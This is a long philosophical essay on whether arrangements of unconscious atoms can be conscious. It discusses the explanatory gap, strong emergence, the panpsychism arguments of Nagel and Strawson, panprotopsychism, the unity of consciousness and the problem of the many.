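David Papineau (2010) argues in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* that there is nothing left to explain, because identities need no explanation. We can ask why Samuel Clemens used the name Mark Twain, but not why Samuel Clemens *was* Mark Twain. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, it likewise makes no sense to ask why their firing is painful.

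Papineau thinks we keep asking why brain states are conscious because we do not really believe that conscious states are brain states. Even materialists say that the brain "gives rise to" consciousness, although nobody says that H₂O gives rise to water. Materialists also find it easy to imagine a zombie, but few people who know that Cicero and Tully were the same man find it easy to imagine Cicero without Tully.

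This answers the demand to explain an identity but gives no reason to believe one. Papineau's reason is the causal argument that a headache could not move an arm unless it were physical. Physicalists who find that argument convincing can accept the identity without explaining it further. Levine would still object that identifying water with H₂O helps us understand the features by which we recognize water, while identifying pain with C-fibre firing does not help us understand the one feature by which we recognize pain.

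Many physicalists appeal to our concepts to explain why the identity is so hard to believe. Foerster describes this strategy as admitting the gap but blaming it on something special about our concepts of consciousness, not on consciousness itself. Papineau proposes that when we think about an experience, we often have it or imagine it. For example, if someone claims that seeing red is a certain activity in V4, a region of the visual cortex, we may imagine red when we think of "seeing red", but "activity in V4" brings no colour to mind. The second phrase can still refer to the experience without producing it, just as the word "thunder" can refer to thunder without being loud. But the difference between the two phrases tempts us to conclude that the second leaves the experience out.

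Pär Sundström objects that the same mistake should make us doubt that seeing red is "John's most salient current experience", but we do not doubt this. Papineau replies that perhaps we imagine red for both halves of that claim, but he admits the matter needs more research.

Physicalists can treat Mary similarly. On their account, she gains a new concept, which requires having seen red, but uses it to think about a brain process she already knew under another description.

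Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, poses a dilemma for physicalists who take this approach. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of Anna that lacks these special concepts, the physical facts do not explain why Anna has them, and there is a new gap. If we cannot, a zombie Anna would have the concepts too. But the zombie would not know what red looks like, and Anna does, so the concepts cannot fully explain Anna's knowledge.

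Physicalists' best reply is that the zombie would have the concepts. They need to explain only why Anna cannot derive truths about experience from physical truths, and the zombie would have the same difficulty. This shows that people would sense a gap even if physicalism were true, but not that physicalism is true. Anyone who doubts the identity will find Anna's knowledge of red as puzzling as before.

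### Do most people sense a hard problem?

Papineau claims that everyone, including materialists, has an intuition that the mind is separate from the brain. He thinks this intuition is not evidence for dualism, because non-physical experiences could not affect what people say. Interactionists can reject both this argument and Frankish's similar one about UFOs.

Psychologists would have to test whether everyone has the intuition. Chalmers reported that when he informally asked academics and students, those who thought there was a further problem outnumbered the others by two or three to one. The PhilPapers survey found a similar result among philosophers, but neither group is typical of the public.

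Across six studies reported in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017) asked people whether science could one day fully explain various mental phenomena, and whether the idea of such an explanation made them uncomfortable. According to the radio station WPSU, participants thought science was much more likely to explain depth perception and touch than pride or love at first sight.

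These results are not what we would expect if people were thinking of the hard problem, which arises equally for touching velvet and falling in love because both feel like something. The participants seem to have been responding to something else, perhaps how complicated or personal a phenomenon is. The question also did not separate the functions of touch from how touch feels, so someone who said that science could explain touch may have been thinking only of nerves and skin.

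In his four 2021 studies, Rodrigo Díaz asked about the hard problem more directly and did not find the intuition widespread. The divided answers in the 2025 comparison of consciousness with digestion do not contradict this, because someone may think for religious reasons that consciousness is non-physical without sensing an explanatory gap. On present evidence, Papineau's claim that everyone shares the intuition is too strong. The argument from the gap could still be sound, just as a mathematical proof can be sound when most people have never thought about the theorem.

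### What the gap means for arrangements

A glass of water is liquid though its molecules are not, and we can explain how the molecules make it so. That explanation justifies treating liquidity as a property of the arrangement and nothing more. Nobody has such an explanation for consciousness, so the comparison with water gives little support to the claim that Anna's atoms together feel pain. That claim has to rest on other evidence, such as the effects of anaesthetics and the causal argument against a separate mind.

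Whether the gap also shows that the claim is *false* depends on the disputed steps. A physicalist who rejects the move from "not entailed" to "not physical" can accept that the gap will never close and still hold that Anna's pain is an activity of her atoms. Even if every step is sound, they show only that the physical properties of atoms and the relations between them do not by themselves determine who is conscious. A property dualist can accept this and say that a law of nature makes Anna's arrangement of unconscious atoms conscious. The zombie argument cannot rule this out without the further principle that a whole can have only what follows from its parts and their relations.

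## Emergence and the argument for conscious atoms

Suppose that Anna's consciousness does not follow from anything physicists could tell us about her atoms. She still need not have a soul, because a further law of nature might link her brain to her experiences (emergence), or her atoms might themselves be conscious (panpsychism). The title of Van Cleve's *Mind -- dust or magic?* (1990) refers to these two options. "Dust" stands for panpsychism, which spreads mind throughout matter, and "magic" for emergence, which seems to produce mind from nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, emergence was the more popular option for most of the twentieth century.

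### Two kinds of emergence

A property of a whole is weakly emergent if the parts lack it but it follows from the parts and their relations. It is strongly emergent if it does not follow without an extra law. Let P be the facts about the parts and their relations, including the general laws of physics. Let Q be the fact that the whole has the property, and let L be the extra law:

> Weak emergence: P implies Q.
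> Strong emergence: P does not imply Q, but P and L together do.

Van Cleve defines a strongly emergent property as one that depends on the parts by a law of nature but not by logic alone. The liquidity of water is only weakly emergent.

*Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925) gives the classic account of strong emergence. It contrasts a clock with silver chloride. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict its behavior from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. But the philosopher C. D. Broad thought that nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride without examining it, even from complete knowledge of silver, chlorine and all their other compounds. As far as anyone then knew, the law connecting its properties with those of its elements was "unique and ultimate".

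Broad saw that even explaining a clock by its parts requires a law about how parts act together. If one tap adds five litres of water a minute to a tank and another adds three, it does not follow logically that both together add eight. They might share a pipe, or one might run hot and the other cold, and the volume would change when the water mixed. The laws that apply to a clock's parts also apply to many other things, whereas Broad's law for silver chloride would apply only to silver chloride.

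Quantum physics has since ruled out chemistry as an example of strong emergence, but Broad had a better example, smell. Closer To Truth's *Broad’s Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors* describes his thought experiment about an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive the smallest parts of matter. The archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia but not its smell.

Broad therefore believed in "trans-physical" laws, which connect physical events with sensory qualities. He thought there must be at least one for each basic kind of quality, such as colour, temperature or sound. We would need such laws even if nothing were really coloured, because they would have to cover the conditions in which a pillar box *seems* red. Broad was much less sure about life. In *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), he encouraged scientists to keep looking for mechanical explanations,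 since even a failed attempt teaches them something. But he warned them not to ignore any new types of law they found.

Someone who believes in trans-physical laws, now usually called psychophysical laws, can accept that there is a hard problem and still hold that Anna is an arrangement of unconscious atoms. On this view, known as property dualism, her brain activity comes with pain because a law connects the two.

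Broad thought many biologists had overlooked a similar option. Dissatisfied with mechanism, they inferred that living things contain a special ingredient, called an entelechy, because they did not realize that ordinary ingredients might obey special laws when combined. People who infer souls or conscious atoms directly from the hard problem overlook the same possibility.

### Which arrangements would be conscious?

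A psychophysical law would have to specify which arrangements are conscious. Chalmers argues that only their organization matters, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among their parts, inputs and outputs. If so, a silicon system organized exactly like Anna's brain would have the same experiences as Anna. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) considers Chalmers's main argument for this view perhaps the strongest available.

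The argument starts with Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has the same organization as Dave but consists of silicon chips. Suppose Robot is not conscious. Now imagine replacing Dave's nerve cells with chips, one at a time, until he is just like Robot. His experience must disappear at some point, and Chalmers considers two ways this could happen:

- **It vanishes suddenly.** Replacing one cell would then switch off a vivid experience, which would be an arbitrary jump unlike any other in nature.
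- **It fades.** Halfway through, a person called Joe sees murky colours and hears only a distant rumble. But Joe's organization is the same as Dave's, so he sincerely reports bright uniforms and a roaring crowd. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person whose brain is working normally could be so wrong about his own experience.

Since he finds both outcomes implausible, Chalmers concludes that Robot is conscious after all.

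Mogensen suggests a third possibility. If the bronze in a statue of Aristotle were replaced with gold, a tiny piece at a time, at some stage it would be unclear whether it was still a bronze statue, but it would never come to depict anyone else. Similarly, if consciousness is a certain pattern of *brain* activity, then as chips replace cells it becomes unclear whether the activity still counts as brain activity. It is therefore unclear whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he never clearly has a faded one.

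This reply faces a difficulty if the surgeon starts with all the cells that handle vision, because Joe might then go blind without noticing. To avoid this result, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience exist only because the whole does, so Joe cannot lose the visual part and keep the rest. Mogensen also mentions Anton syndrome, in which blind people insist that they can see, as a sign that such errors sometimes happen.

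The reply requires borderline cases in which there is no fact about whether something is conscious. Chalmers finds these hard to accept. Mogensen answers that because brains evolved gradually, a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals is also hard to believe in. This is a reasonable defence for someone who thinks consciousness is brain activity. It works less well for a strong emergentist, because a basic law of nature that mentioned brains would be as vague as the word "brain", and the basic laws of physics are not vague in that way. Anyone who believes in psychophysical laws therefore still has some reason to expect them to depend on organization. Chalmers's argument cannot show that such laws exist, since it starts from the fact that Dave is conscious and concerns only who else would be conscious.

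### Nagel's four premises

Thomas Nagel did not believe in unexplained psychophysical laws. Nagel's 1979 essay *Panpsychism* derives panpsychism from four premises:

1. **Material composition.** Living things consist entirely of matter, and any matter would do.
2. **Nonreductionism.** Mental states are not physical properties, and physical properties alone do not imply them.
3. **Realism.** Mental states are still properties of the organism, because there is no soul for them to belong to.
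4. **Nonemergence.** Apart from its relations to other things, all of a complex system's properties derive from the properties of its parts and their effects on one another.

To illustrate the first premise, Nagel imagines bringing matter from another galaxy to Earth and growing grass in it. A cow eats the grass, a pregnant woman drinks the cow's milk, and some of that matter ends up in her child's brain. So if the atoms in Anna's brain have some special property that makes consciousness possible, all atoms must have it.

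The second premise implies that Anna's pain does not derive from the physical properties of her atoms. The fourth premise requires that it derive from some of their properties, so her atoms must have nonphysical properties. A strong emergentist can accept the first three premises, and therefore the conclusion that an arrangement of atoms is conscious, but must reject the fourth.

Nagel defends the fourth premise with the view that a real cause *makes* its effect happen. Given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure cannot be heated beyond a certain point without boiling, and the shape and weight of a diamond follow from its atoms in the same way. But a psychophysical law would be only a generalization that whenever an organism is in physical state P, it is in mental state M. Nagel argues that if nothing about P makes M happen, M has no causal explanation.

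The strength of this argument depends on what a basic law is. Nagel thinks an electron's charge and mass imply how it will interact with other things. If so, a law that merely attached pain to brains would be unusual. But if the laws about charge simply hold, a psychophysical law could simply hold too. Nagel says he does not believe the world is like that, but he allows that this view would avoid his conclusion.

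He was not confident about the rest of the argument either. He thought Realism might be its weakest premise, and wrote that when a mouse is frightened, it does not seem to him that a small material object is frightened. He accepted the premise because he could find nothing better for the fear to belong to. But he called the argument by elimination "that fatal step in the philosophy of mind", since we have no reason to think we have considered every possibility. He ended by adding panpsychism to the list of "hopelessly unacceptable" solutions to the mind-body problem.

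### Strawson's argument

Strawson reached a similar conclusion in 2006 with much more confidence. He addressed physicalists who accept that experience is real, and told them that they ought to be panpsychists. By "physical" he means whatever general kind of thing tables, chairs and experiences belong to, so he does not assume that physicists can describe everything physical. His argument runs roughly as follows:

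1. Experience is real.
2. Everything concrete is physical and consists of ultimates, the basic constituents of the world.
3. If experience emerges from ultimates, something about the ultimates must account for it.
4. Nothing about wholly unconscious ultimates could account for it.
5. Therefore at least some ultimates are conscious.

Strawson accepts that wholes often have properties that their parts lack. Molecules that are not liquid can form a liquid, and eleven players can form a cricket team. When we heat a thin layer of oil evenly from below, it forms hexagonal cells of moving fluid. He says we find such cases easy to understand because we start with shapes, sizes, masses, charges and motions and end with more of the same, whereas moving from these to experience would be a different kind of step.

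He compares it to getting extended things, which take up space, from things that have no size at all. He considers this absurd, but mathematicians do something similar:

> length of each point between 0 and 1 = 0
> length of the whole line from 0 to 1 = 1

A line can have length even though its points have none, because lengths are guaranteed to add up only for pieces that can be put in a list, even an endless one, and the points on a line cannot be listed. In a simpler example, two particles with no size, placed a metre apart, form a pair that is a metre across.

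Strawson knows that many people accept such examples. He replies that nothing concrete could exist at a mathematical point, because there would be no room for it. But if there are no unextended things, we can learn little from the comparison about what they could form. He then tries a more extreme case, in which things that are not in space at all combine to form space. He rejects this too, though he admits that he knows "almost nothing" about it. Some physicists suspect that space and time derive from something more basic. Strawson says that if they are right, space was not a good analogy for experience. This reply protects his conclusion, but it means the analogy gives that conclusion little support.

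His argument establishes at most that *some* ultimates are conscious, a view he calls micropsychism. To reach panpsychism, he adds that it would be strange if some ultimates were conscious and others were not.

### More than the fallacy of division

Someone who infers that Anna's atoms are conscious merely because she is conscious commits the fallacy of division, the reverse of the fallacy of composition.

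Nagel and Strawson accept that most properties of wholes do not belong to the parts, but each gives a reason for treating consciousness as an exception. A critic therefore has to challenge that reason, not the form of the argument. Their conclusion is also weaker than the fallacy of division would suggest. Strawson does not claim that electrons feel pain or make decisions, and he does not believe that stones and tables are conscious.

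### Can emergence be brute?

Strawson's third premise rules out "brute" emergence, in which nothing about the parts accounts for the new property. He says such emergence would be a miracle every time it happened. But a miracle breaks a law of nature, and strong emergentists think Anna's pain arises according to one. Strawson allows that the basic properties of ultimates may have no explanation, so it is hard to see why a basic psychophysical law would be a miracle.

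Stubenberg's *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* reviews the book in which seventeen commentaries on Strawson's paper appeared. In one of them, Frank Jackson suggested that fundamental laws might lead from complex arrangements of unconscious things to consciousness. Stubenberg wonders whether this is just brute emergence again. It probably is, but that does not make it impossible. Strawson could insist that if Anna's pain depends on a law as well as on her atoms, it does not "emerge" from the atoms alone. A strong emergentist can stop calling the pain emergent and still hold that it depends on such a law.

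Strawson also warns that if emergence can be brute, anything might happen, even that abstract things might produce concrete ones or that adding positive numbers might give a negative number. But someone can accept one unexplained law because brains seem to be conscious, without accepting others that have no evidence. And no law of nature could change the result of an addition.

Fiona Macpherson and Colin McGinn questioned whether experience has to emerge from anything, since it might be a basic feature of the world that becomes attached to brains when they are complex enough. In reply, Strawson stresses that he was arguing with physicalists, who usually assume that the smallest things determine everything else. Sam Coleman named this assumption "smallism". Strawson's answer is fair, but it limits what he has shown, because a property dualist can appeal to basic laws about brains even though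 a physicalist who believes in smallism cannot.

Strawson has little to offer against property dualists except the intuition that experience cannot come from what is wholly unconscious, which he himself calls "unargued". He also challenges emergentists by saying that if unconscious things could produce experience, it should be equally possible for experiences to produce something wholly non-experiential. An emergentist can reply that both are possible but that we have evidence of only the first.

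Several of his critics thought the intuition might just reflect ignorance. Rosenthal suggested that once we know the laws governing experience, its emergence might seem no stranger than the emergence of liquidity. The earlier history of intuitions about emergence gives Rosenthal's suggestion some support, although nobody has found the laws yet.

### Hair in bread

McGinn's *Consciousness, Atomism, and the Ancient Greeks* compares panpsychism with Anaxagoras's theory that bread contains tiny portions of hair. McGinn calls the theory "Pan-hairism" and suggests that a more cautious Anaxagoras might have spoken of "proto-hairs". He grants that explaining where hair comes from was a real problem. We now know that the body breaks down proteins in food and uses the pieces to build keratin, the main protein in hair, so the food doesn't need to contain any hair.

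The comparison is a good warning against moving from "I cannot see how this could arise" to "it must have been there all along". But once we know how the atoms in a hair fit together, nothing about the hair itself remains to be explained, and panpsychists deny that the same is true of pain. Strawson happily accepted the label "Anaxagorean panpsychist", which another commentator, Catherine Wilson, had given him, though he is Anaxagorean only about experience.

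### Unknown properties and small experiences

Daniel Stoljar accused Strawson of inconsistency. Strawson says that we know very little about the nature of matter, yet he claims to know that no unconscious matter could produce experience. If we know so little, the unknown non-experiential facts that Stoljar suggests might produce it.

Strawson replies that he never said we were *completely* ignorant. He compares Stoljar's suggestion to saying that "not P" might imply P. The comparison is unfair, because facts about molecules that are not liquid can imply, without contradiction, that a glass of water is liquid. When we call a property "non-experiential", we say only what it is not, and there may be many kinds of non-experiential property. Stoljar does not identify the kind we need, but Strawson has to rule out all of them.

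Goff (2006), in *Experiences Don't Sum*, argues that panpsychism also needs brute emergence. Even if each of a billion particles in a brain feels slight pain, it is unclear why there should be a further subject, the person, who feels something too. Goff considers this as mysterious as getting experience from unconscious matter. Strawson answers that getting experience from other experience is "not nearly as bad".

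Goff also thinks that Strawson cannot attribute the mystery to human ignorance. To rule out the view that experience is nothing but brain activity as scientists describe it, Strawson assumes that we know the nature of our experience just by having it. But if we knew its whole nature, and it consisted of a billion smaller experiences, we should notice them, and we do not. Strawson replies that we know its nature only in certain respects. This answers Goff's objection but weakens Strawson's case, since the hidden part of an experience might then be physical and non-experiential. He would have to explain how the part we know rules this out.

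### What physics leaves out

The panpsychist has another argument, which does not depend on whether emergence can be brute. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington both argued that physicists discover only the structure of the world. Charge is an example. The force F between two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r is:

> F = kq₁q₂/r²

where k is a constant. The equation tells us how strongly charged things push or pull one another. It does not tell us what charge is like apart from this. Russell wrote of the physical world that "it is only its mathematical properties that we can discover". Eddington said that physicists know an atom only through the readings on their instruments.

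In *Emergent Panpsychism*, Bruentrup explains the idea with an example from chess. The rules define a rook entirely by how it moves, but an actual game needs something that moves that way, such as a piece of wood. If physicists define particles by what they do, the question is what corresponds to the wood.

Eddington answered that when scientists examine his brain, they get instrument readings like any others, but he also knows from the inside that consciousness lies behind them. He found it "rather silly" to assume that what lies behind all other readings is incompatible with thought, and then to wonder where thought comes from. Nothing in physics, he argued, prevents an assemblage of atoms from being conscious because of a nature that physicists do not describe. If he is right, the hard problem arises from an incomplete description of atoms and is no reason to deny that arrangements of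 atoms are conscious.

The same point weakens the case for saying that no atom is conscious. One might think physicists have shown this, since their equations describe electrons very well without mentioning experience. But we would expect the same equations either way:

> P(equations omit experience | electrons are conscious) ≈ P(equations omit experience | electrons are not conscious)

The omission is therefore hardly evidence. Peter Simons objected to Strawson that quarks and other particles appear to have nothing like experience. This is true, but it is not clear what experience in a particle would look like.

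However, Russell and Eddington give little positive reason to think that electrons *are* conscious. A brain is a poor sample for drawing conclusions about electrons, just as stones are a poor sample for drawing conclusions about brains. Russell himself was mostly agnostic about the inner nature of matter. Goff says in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness* that the view Russell defended in 1927 was not quite a form of panpsychism.

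Other critics doubt that matter has a hidden nature. William Lycan suggested that a particle may be nothing more than its relations to other things. If so, it has no hidden nature that could be conscious. Rosenthal thought physicists had already learned about more than structure when they discovered mass, charge and spin.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem in 1928. Any four coins can be ordered by some relation, because we can list which comes before which. So if we say only that the coins have this structure, we say no more than that there are four of them. If physicists knew only structure in this thin sense, they would know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains. Russell's claim needs a small correction, because physicists also know which relations are real causes, such as the force between two charges. But this still leaves open what a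 charged thing is like in itself.

On balance, physics does not support the claim that no atom is conscious, although it appears to. The remaining reasons to accept the claim are that we have no direct sign of experience in atoms, and that a theory without conscious atoms is simpler if it can explain everything else. The hard problem raises the question of whether such a theory can do so.

### A middle position

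Panprotopsychists agree that atoms have properties that physicists do not describe, but they deny that these properties, which they call protophenomenal, are experiences. According to Goff, protophenomenal properties make up consciousness when combined in the right ways. Nagel had allowed for this view when he wrote that the properties he inferred might be neither mental nor physical, although he was willing to call that view panpsychism too.

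| View | What determines that Anna is conscious | Are her atoms conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physicalism | The physical properties of her atoms and the relations between them | No |
| Strong emergence | The same, plus psychophysical laws | No |
| Panprotopsychism | The same as physicalism, plus protophenomenal properties | No |
| Panpsychism | The same as physicalism, plus the experiences of her atoms | Yes |

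Panprotopsychism is attractive because it keeps the ordinary view of atoms without adding special laws for brains. If we knew all the properties of Anna's atoms, including the hidden ones, we could see that they make her conscious. Her consciousness would then be weakly emergent, and a zombie would be possible only if its atoms lacked some of those properties.

Strawson objects that "proto-experiential" could mean two things. If the hidden properties are already experiences of some kind, the view is panpsychism. If they are not, we still do not know how experience could come from them. The second point is right, and panprotopsychists have no idea yet what the explanation would be, but this does not show that panprotopsychism is false. Chalmers's argument that structure can explain only more structure does not apply here, because protophenomenal properties are not structural.

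McGinn's proposal is similar. He suggests that conscious states may consist of a few kinds of hidden unit, which combine to produce seeing red or feeling pain as chemical atoms combine to produce salt or water. He does not assume that the units are mental, or even that they belong to ordinary matter. He admits that he has no idea what they are like, which is much the same position Democritus was in when he proposed that matter consists of atoms.

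Bruentrup develops a different compromise that combines panpsychism with strong emergence. Most current panpsychists hold that small experiences constitute larger ones, so nothing new has to emerge. Bruentrup doubts that this view leaves people enough control over their own actions, and explores the view that a person's unified consciousness is something new that emerges from simpler experiences. Alfred North Whitehead held a version of this second view.

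A panpsychist who allows strong emergence loses most of Nagel's argument, because its fourth premise rules out strong emergence for experiences as well as for brains. Bruentrup sees an important difference between the two cases. When a new experience emerges from simpler ones, both are mental, but if experience emerged from wholly unconscious matter, a new basic kind of thing would appear. This may be a reason to find the first sort of emergence less surprising. But once a panpsychist accepts that a whole can have a kind of consciousness that does not follow from its parts, it is harder to insist that the parts must be conscious at all.

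## Many atoms and one conscious subject

Anna's brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, yet when she smells coffee while listening to the radio, one person has both experiences. Clarke argued that no divisible thing could be a single conscious being, and philosophers have defended versions of this argument ever since. It is a problem for panpsychists as well as physicalists, because even if the parts of a brain were conscious, they would still be many conscious things rather than one.

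### Twelve people and one sentence

William James gave the best-known version in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined twelve people who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether they stand in a row or crowd together, and however hard each thinks of their own word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

James made the same point about feelings when he attacked the theory that minds consist of tiny pieces of "mind-stuff". Each of a hundred feelings stays as it was, however closely we pack them together. If a consciousness of the whole group did appear, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could deduce from the others. James believed that things combine only by acting together on something else. When two horses on opposite banks of a canal tow a barge straight ahead, their pulls combine only in the barge. A soul could play the part of the barge,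 although James decided that psychology could do without one.

The people in the row resemble Clarke's scattered particles, since they barely affect one another. If they pass the words along, the last person may end up thinking the whole sentence, but that person is then thinking it alone. In a brain, by contrast, no nerve cell receives the whole sentence, but the cells together can work out what it means and produce a reply. James's example leaves open whether things that process a sentence together could also be conscious of it together. In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), he changed his mind and accepted that small experiences can form larger ones, though he felt he had to give up ordinary logic to say so.

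Immanuel Kant had already examined this kind of argument in the first edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), and he thought nobody could justify it. In the version he considered, several beings who each had one word of a verse in mind would not together be thinking the verse, so whatever thinks must be simple, meaning that it has no parts. Kant replied that the thought of a verse contains many ideas, and as far as we can tell from the concept of a thought, its unity might come from many things acting together, as the motion of a body combines the motions of its parts. Experience cannot settle the matter either, because we find only that each of us has to think of all our thoughts as belonging to one "I". The idea of this "I" is simple because it has almost no content, which does not show that the thing it refers to has no parts.

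Kant's criticism is convincing. Twelve jurors can reach one verdict, so a single result can come from something with parts. But we understand how twelve votes make a verdict, while Kant does not explain how a group of things could have one experience.

### Why a pair of people feels nothing

Barnett, in *You are Simple*, tries to reach the same conclusion by a different route. If Anna and Max each pinch an arm, each feels a pain, but the pair of them feels nothing. Barnett takes it as obvious that no pair of people could ever be conscious, and asks why. He tests four explanations before offering his own:

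| Suggested explanation | Barnett's test |
|---|---|
| A pair has too few parts. | The whole population of the world is no better a candidate for consciousness. |
| The parts do not interact in the right way. | Shrink two people and train them to do the work of the two halves of a brain. The body behaves normally, but the pair inside its head still feels nothing. |
| The parts are of the wrong kind. | A pair of carrots, dogs, electrons or neurons is no better. |
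| A pair is a mere collection, not a structure. | The brain-like system that the two shrunken people form is a structure, and it is no better either. |

Barnett argues that a pair of people cannot be conscious because it has parts, not because it lacks the right number of the right parts in the right structure. He imagines moving each of your neurons to its own container, miles from the others, and linking them by radio so that they work as before. On Mondays the neurons rest, and people operate the radios for them. It seems absurd that you could be this system of people on a Monday, and Barnett thinks it is just as absurd that you could be the system of neurons on a Tuesday. He concludes that no brain or body can be conscious, since these have parts too.

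Barnett does not expect this to persuade a confident materialist. The third test is one weak point, because the two halves of Anna's brain are also a pair, and a materialist thinks that, connected as they are, they make up something conscious. We may be certain that no pair of people is conscious without being certain that the same is true of every pair of things.

A materialist could also propose that no conscious being has other conscious beings as parts. This would rule out the pair of people and the Monday system but allow a conscious brain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added such a rule to his functionalist theory in 1967, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single thing that feels pain. Barnett replies that the rule conflicts with functionalism:

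- A system's organization determines whether it is conscious, whatever its parts are.
- No system of conscious beings is conscious.
- People could form a system with any organization we like.
- Therefore no system of any kind is conscious.

The argument is valid, so a functionalist has to reject the second line, which is easier to defend than it sounds. Ned Block imagined tiny aliens in spaceships gradually taking over the work of every particle in our bodies, and concluded that the resulting system would be conscious, since we are conscious systems. Barnett objects that this assumes we are systems. But his second line rests only on the feeling that a conscious crowd is absurd, and that feeling may be unreliable.

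His last example suggests why. He imagines looking at a human body through magical goggles that reveal its particles, so that it resembles the night sky. It seems that such a scattering of particles could not taste French fries. But a lake would look much the same through the goggles, and nobody would guess that it was wet. We are not misled about the lake because we can explain how its particles make it wet.

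Rory Madden offers another explanation of the feeling. According to Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, he thinks our everyday idea of a conscious subject requires it to be in one piece. Pairs of people fail this requirement, and the goggles make a body seem to fail it too. If Madden is right, Barnett's examples are evidence about our idea of a subject, and that idea could be wrong. But Rickabaugh (2025), in *Why There is No Us in Consciousness*, maintains that nobody has yet defeated Barnett's argument.

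### One atom fewer

Take one atom away from Anna's brain and a nearly identical arrangement remains. It was there all along, as part of the larger one. Since we could have picked any of the 10²⁶ atoms, there are at least that many such arrangements. Her brain's edges are also unclear, because at any moment some atoms are entering or leaving. If there are *n* borderline atoms, and each may be in or out, then:

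> number of candidates for Anna's brain = 2ⁿ

Thirty borderline atoms are enough for over a billion candidates. If one of them is conscious, why not the rest?

Philosophers call this the problem of the many. Peter Unger raised it in 1980 about things such as clouds, and later applied it to people in *The Mental Problems of the Many*. He asked whether billions of overlapping brains correspond to one experiencer or to billions. He also thought that free choice is a reason to doubt that there are billions. If each experiencer were really free to choose tea or coffee, it would be an incredible coincidence that they always agreed.

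Whether there is one cloud in the sky or a billion hardly matters, but Jonathan Simon argued in "The Hard Problem of the Many" (2017) that the number does matter with people because, other things being equal, we ought to relieve the pain of more experiencers rather than fewer. A large person has vastly more overlapping candidates than a small one, so if each candidate were an experiencer, doctors should treat the large person first.

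Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, turns the puzzle into an argument:

1. There is exactly one conscious being in Anna's chair.
2. If physicalism is true, at least one of the overlapping candidates is conscious.
3. If physicalism is true and one candidate is conscious, several are.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

Cutter's main reason for the third premise is that the difference between agony and no feeling could not consist in a tiny physical difference. A tiny physical difference could cause it, just as one more straw can break a camel's back. But the difference between a healthy camel and one with a broken back cannot consist in the position of a few atoms.

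A physicalist could answer that exactly one candidate is conscious but that it is vague which one. This works well for tables, because nothing important depends on which collection of atoms we call the table. But Cutter points out that, applied to pain, this answer would put each candidate in a very odd condition, with no fact about whether it is in agony or feels nothing.

Theodore Sider offers another answer, based on what he calls maximal properties. If a thing has a maximal property, its large parts do not. Being a house is an example. A house without one of its windows could be a house, but while the window is in place, the rest of the building is not a second house. If consciousness is maximal, the rest of Anna's brain is not a second conscious being. Cutter calls this "a wretched subterfuge", borrowing a phrase from Kant. The smaller arrangement would still be just like a possible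 being in agony, and it is little comfort that we refuse to call it conscious because of what surrounds it.

It is better for a physicalist to reject the first premise and say that the many subjects share one experience. Luke Roelofs argues in *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* that if a person and their brain are both conscious, there is not twice as much consciousness as we thought. In reply to Simon, Roelofs suggests that when we ask how many beings are in pain, we should count those that are almost identical as one. Cutter objects that if one being is in pain, causing a second being to feel the same pain would make things worse. That is plausible for Anna and Max, but much less plausible for two beings that differ by one atom, because relieving the pain of either also relieves the other's.

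Dualists can say that all the overlapping brains together support one soul. Property dualists can say that a law of nature picks one candidate, perhaps at random, to have the experience. Simon has considered laws under which subjects repel one another and so never come too close together. Any of these proposals would give the right number of subjects, but only because philosophers chose it for that purpose. Cutter admits that under other psychophysical laws, dualists would also get too many subjects.

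None of this undermines the argument by elimination, which concludes that at least one arrangement of atoms is conscious, not that exactly one is.

### Merricks and the missing finger

Trenton Merricks used a similar puzzle to argue that the features and relations of a thing's atoms do not determine whether the thing is conscious. Suppose Anna loses a finger. The remaining atoms now make up a conscious person. Just before the accident, the same atoms had the same features and almost exactly the same relations to one another. If those features and relations were enough for consciousness, the atoms made up a conscious being then too, in addition to Anna. But only one conscious being was present, so Merricks concludes that the features and relations were not enough.

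He does not infer that Anna has a soul, since he thinks people are living organisms. His conclusion also doesn't refute physicalism. Sider can reply that the rest of Anna was not conscious before the accident because it was part of something larger, and that this too is a fact about atoms, though not only about the atoms in the rest of Anna. Physicalists can accept that whether a being is conscious depends partly on atoms outside it, as long as all the atoms in the world together determine who is conscious.

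Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on what a thing is like in itself, and this reply conflicts with that. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, finds the same conflict in integrated information theory. That theory identifies consciousness with a maximum of integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole and not just as separate parts. Whether a system has the maximum depends on its surroundings, since an overlapping system might have more. So a change outside Anna's brain could end her consciousness without altering anything inside it. Cutter's property dualist can avoid the conflict by saying that the maximum only *causes* consciousness, which is itself intrinsic.

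### How could small subjects form a large one?

Panpsychists face James's objection directly, because they say that Anna consists of conscious particles. William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. It matters especially for those who became panpsychists to avoid an unexplained jump from matter to mind. As Roelofs (2020) puts it, their explanation of human consciousness has to "do better than physicalist explanations", but critics say it does not.

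In *The Real Combination Problem*, Sam Coleman separates the combination of qualities from the combination of subjects. He sees no great difficulty in combining qualities. Red and blue paint make purple, and the flavours of a meal blend into one overall taste. He thinks the difficulty lies in combining subjects, which he thinks of as points of view.

He takes a water molecule as his model. When hydrogen and oxygen atoms combine, they share electrons and so change each other, but all three atoms survive in the molecule. Suppose one tiny subject, Red, sees nothing but red, and another, Blue, sees nothing but blue. If only one point of view is left after they combine, at least one of them has not survived. If only their original two are left, they have not formed anything larger. So there must be a third subject, Ub, whose point of view contains the other two.

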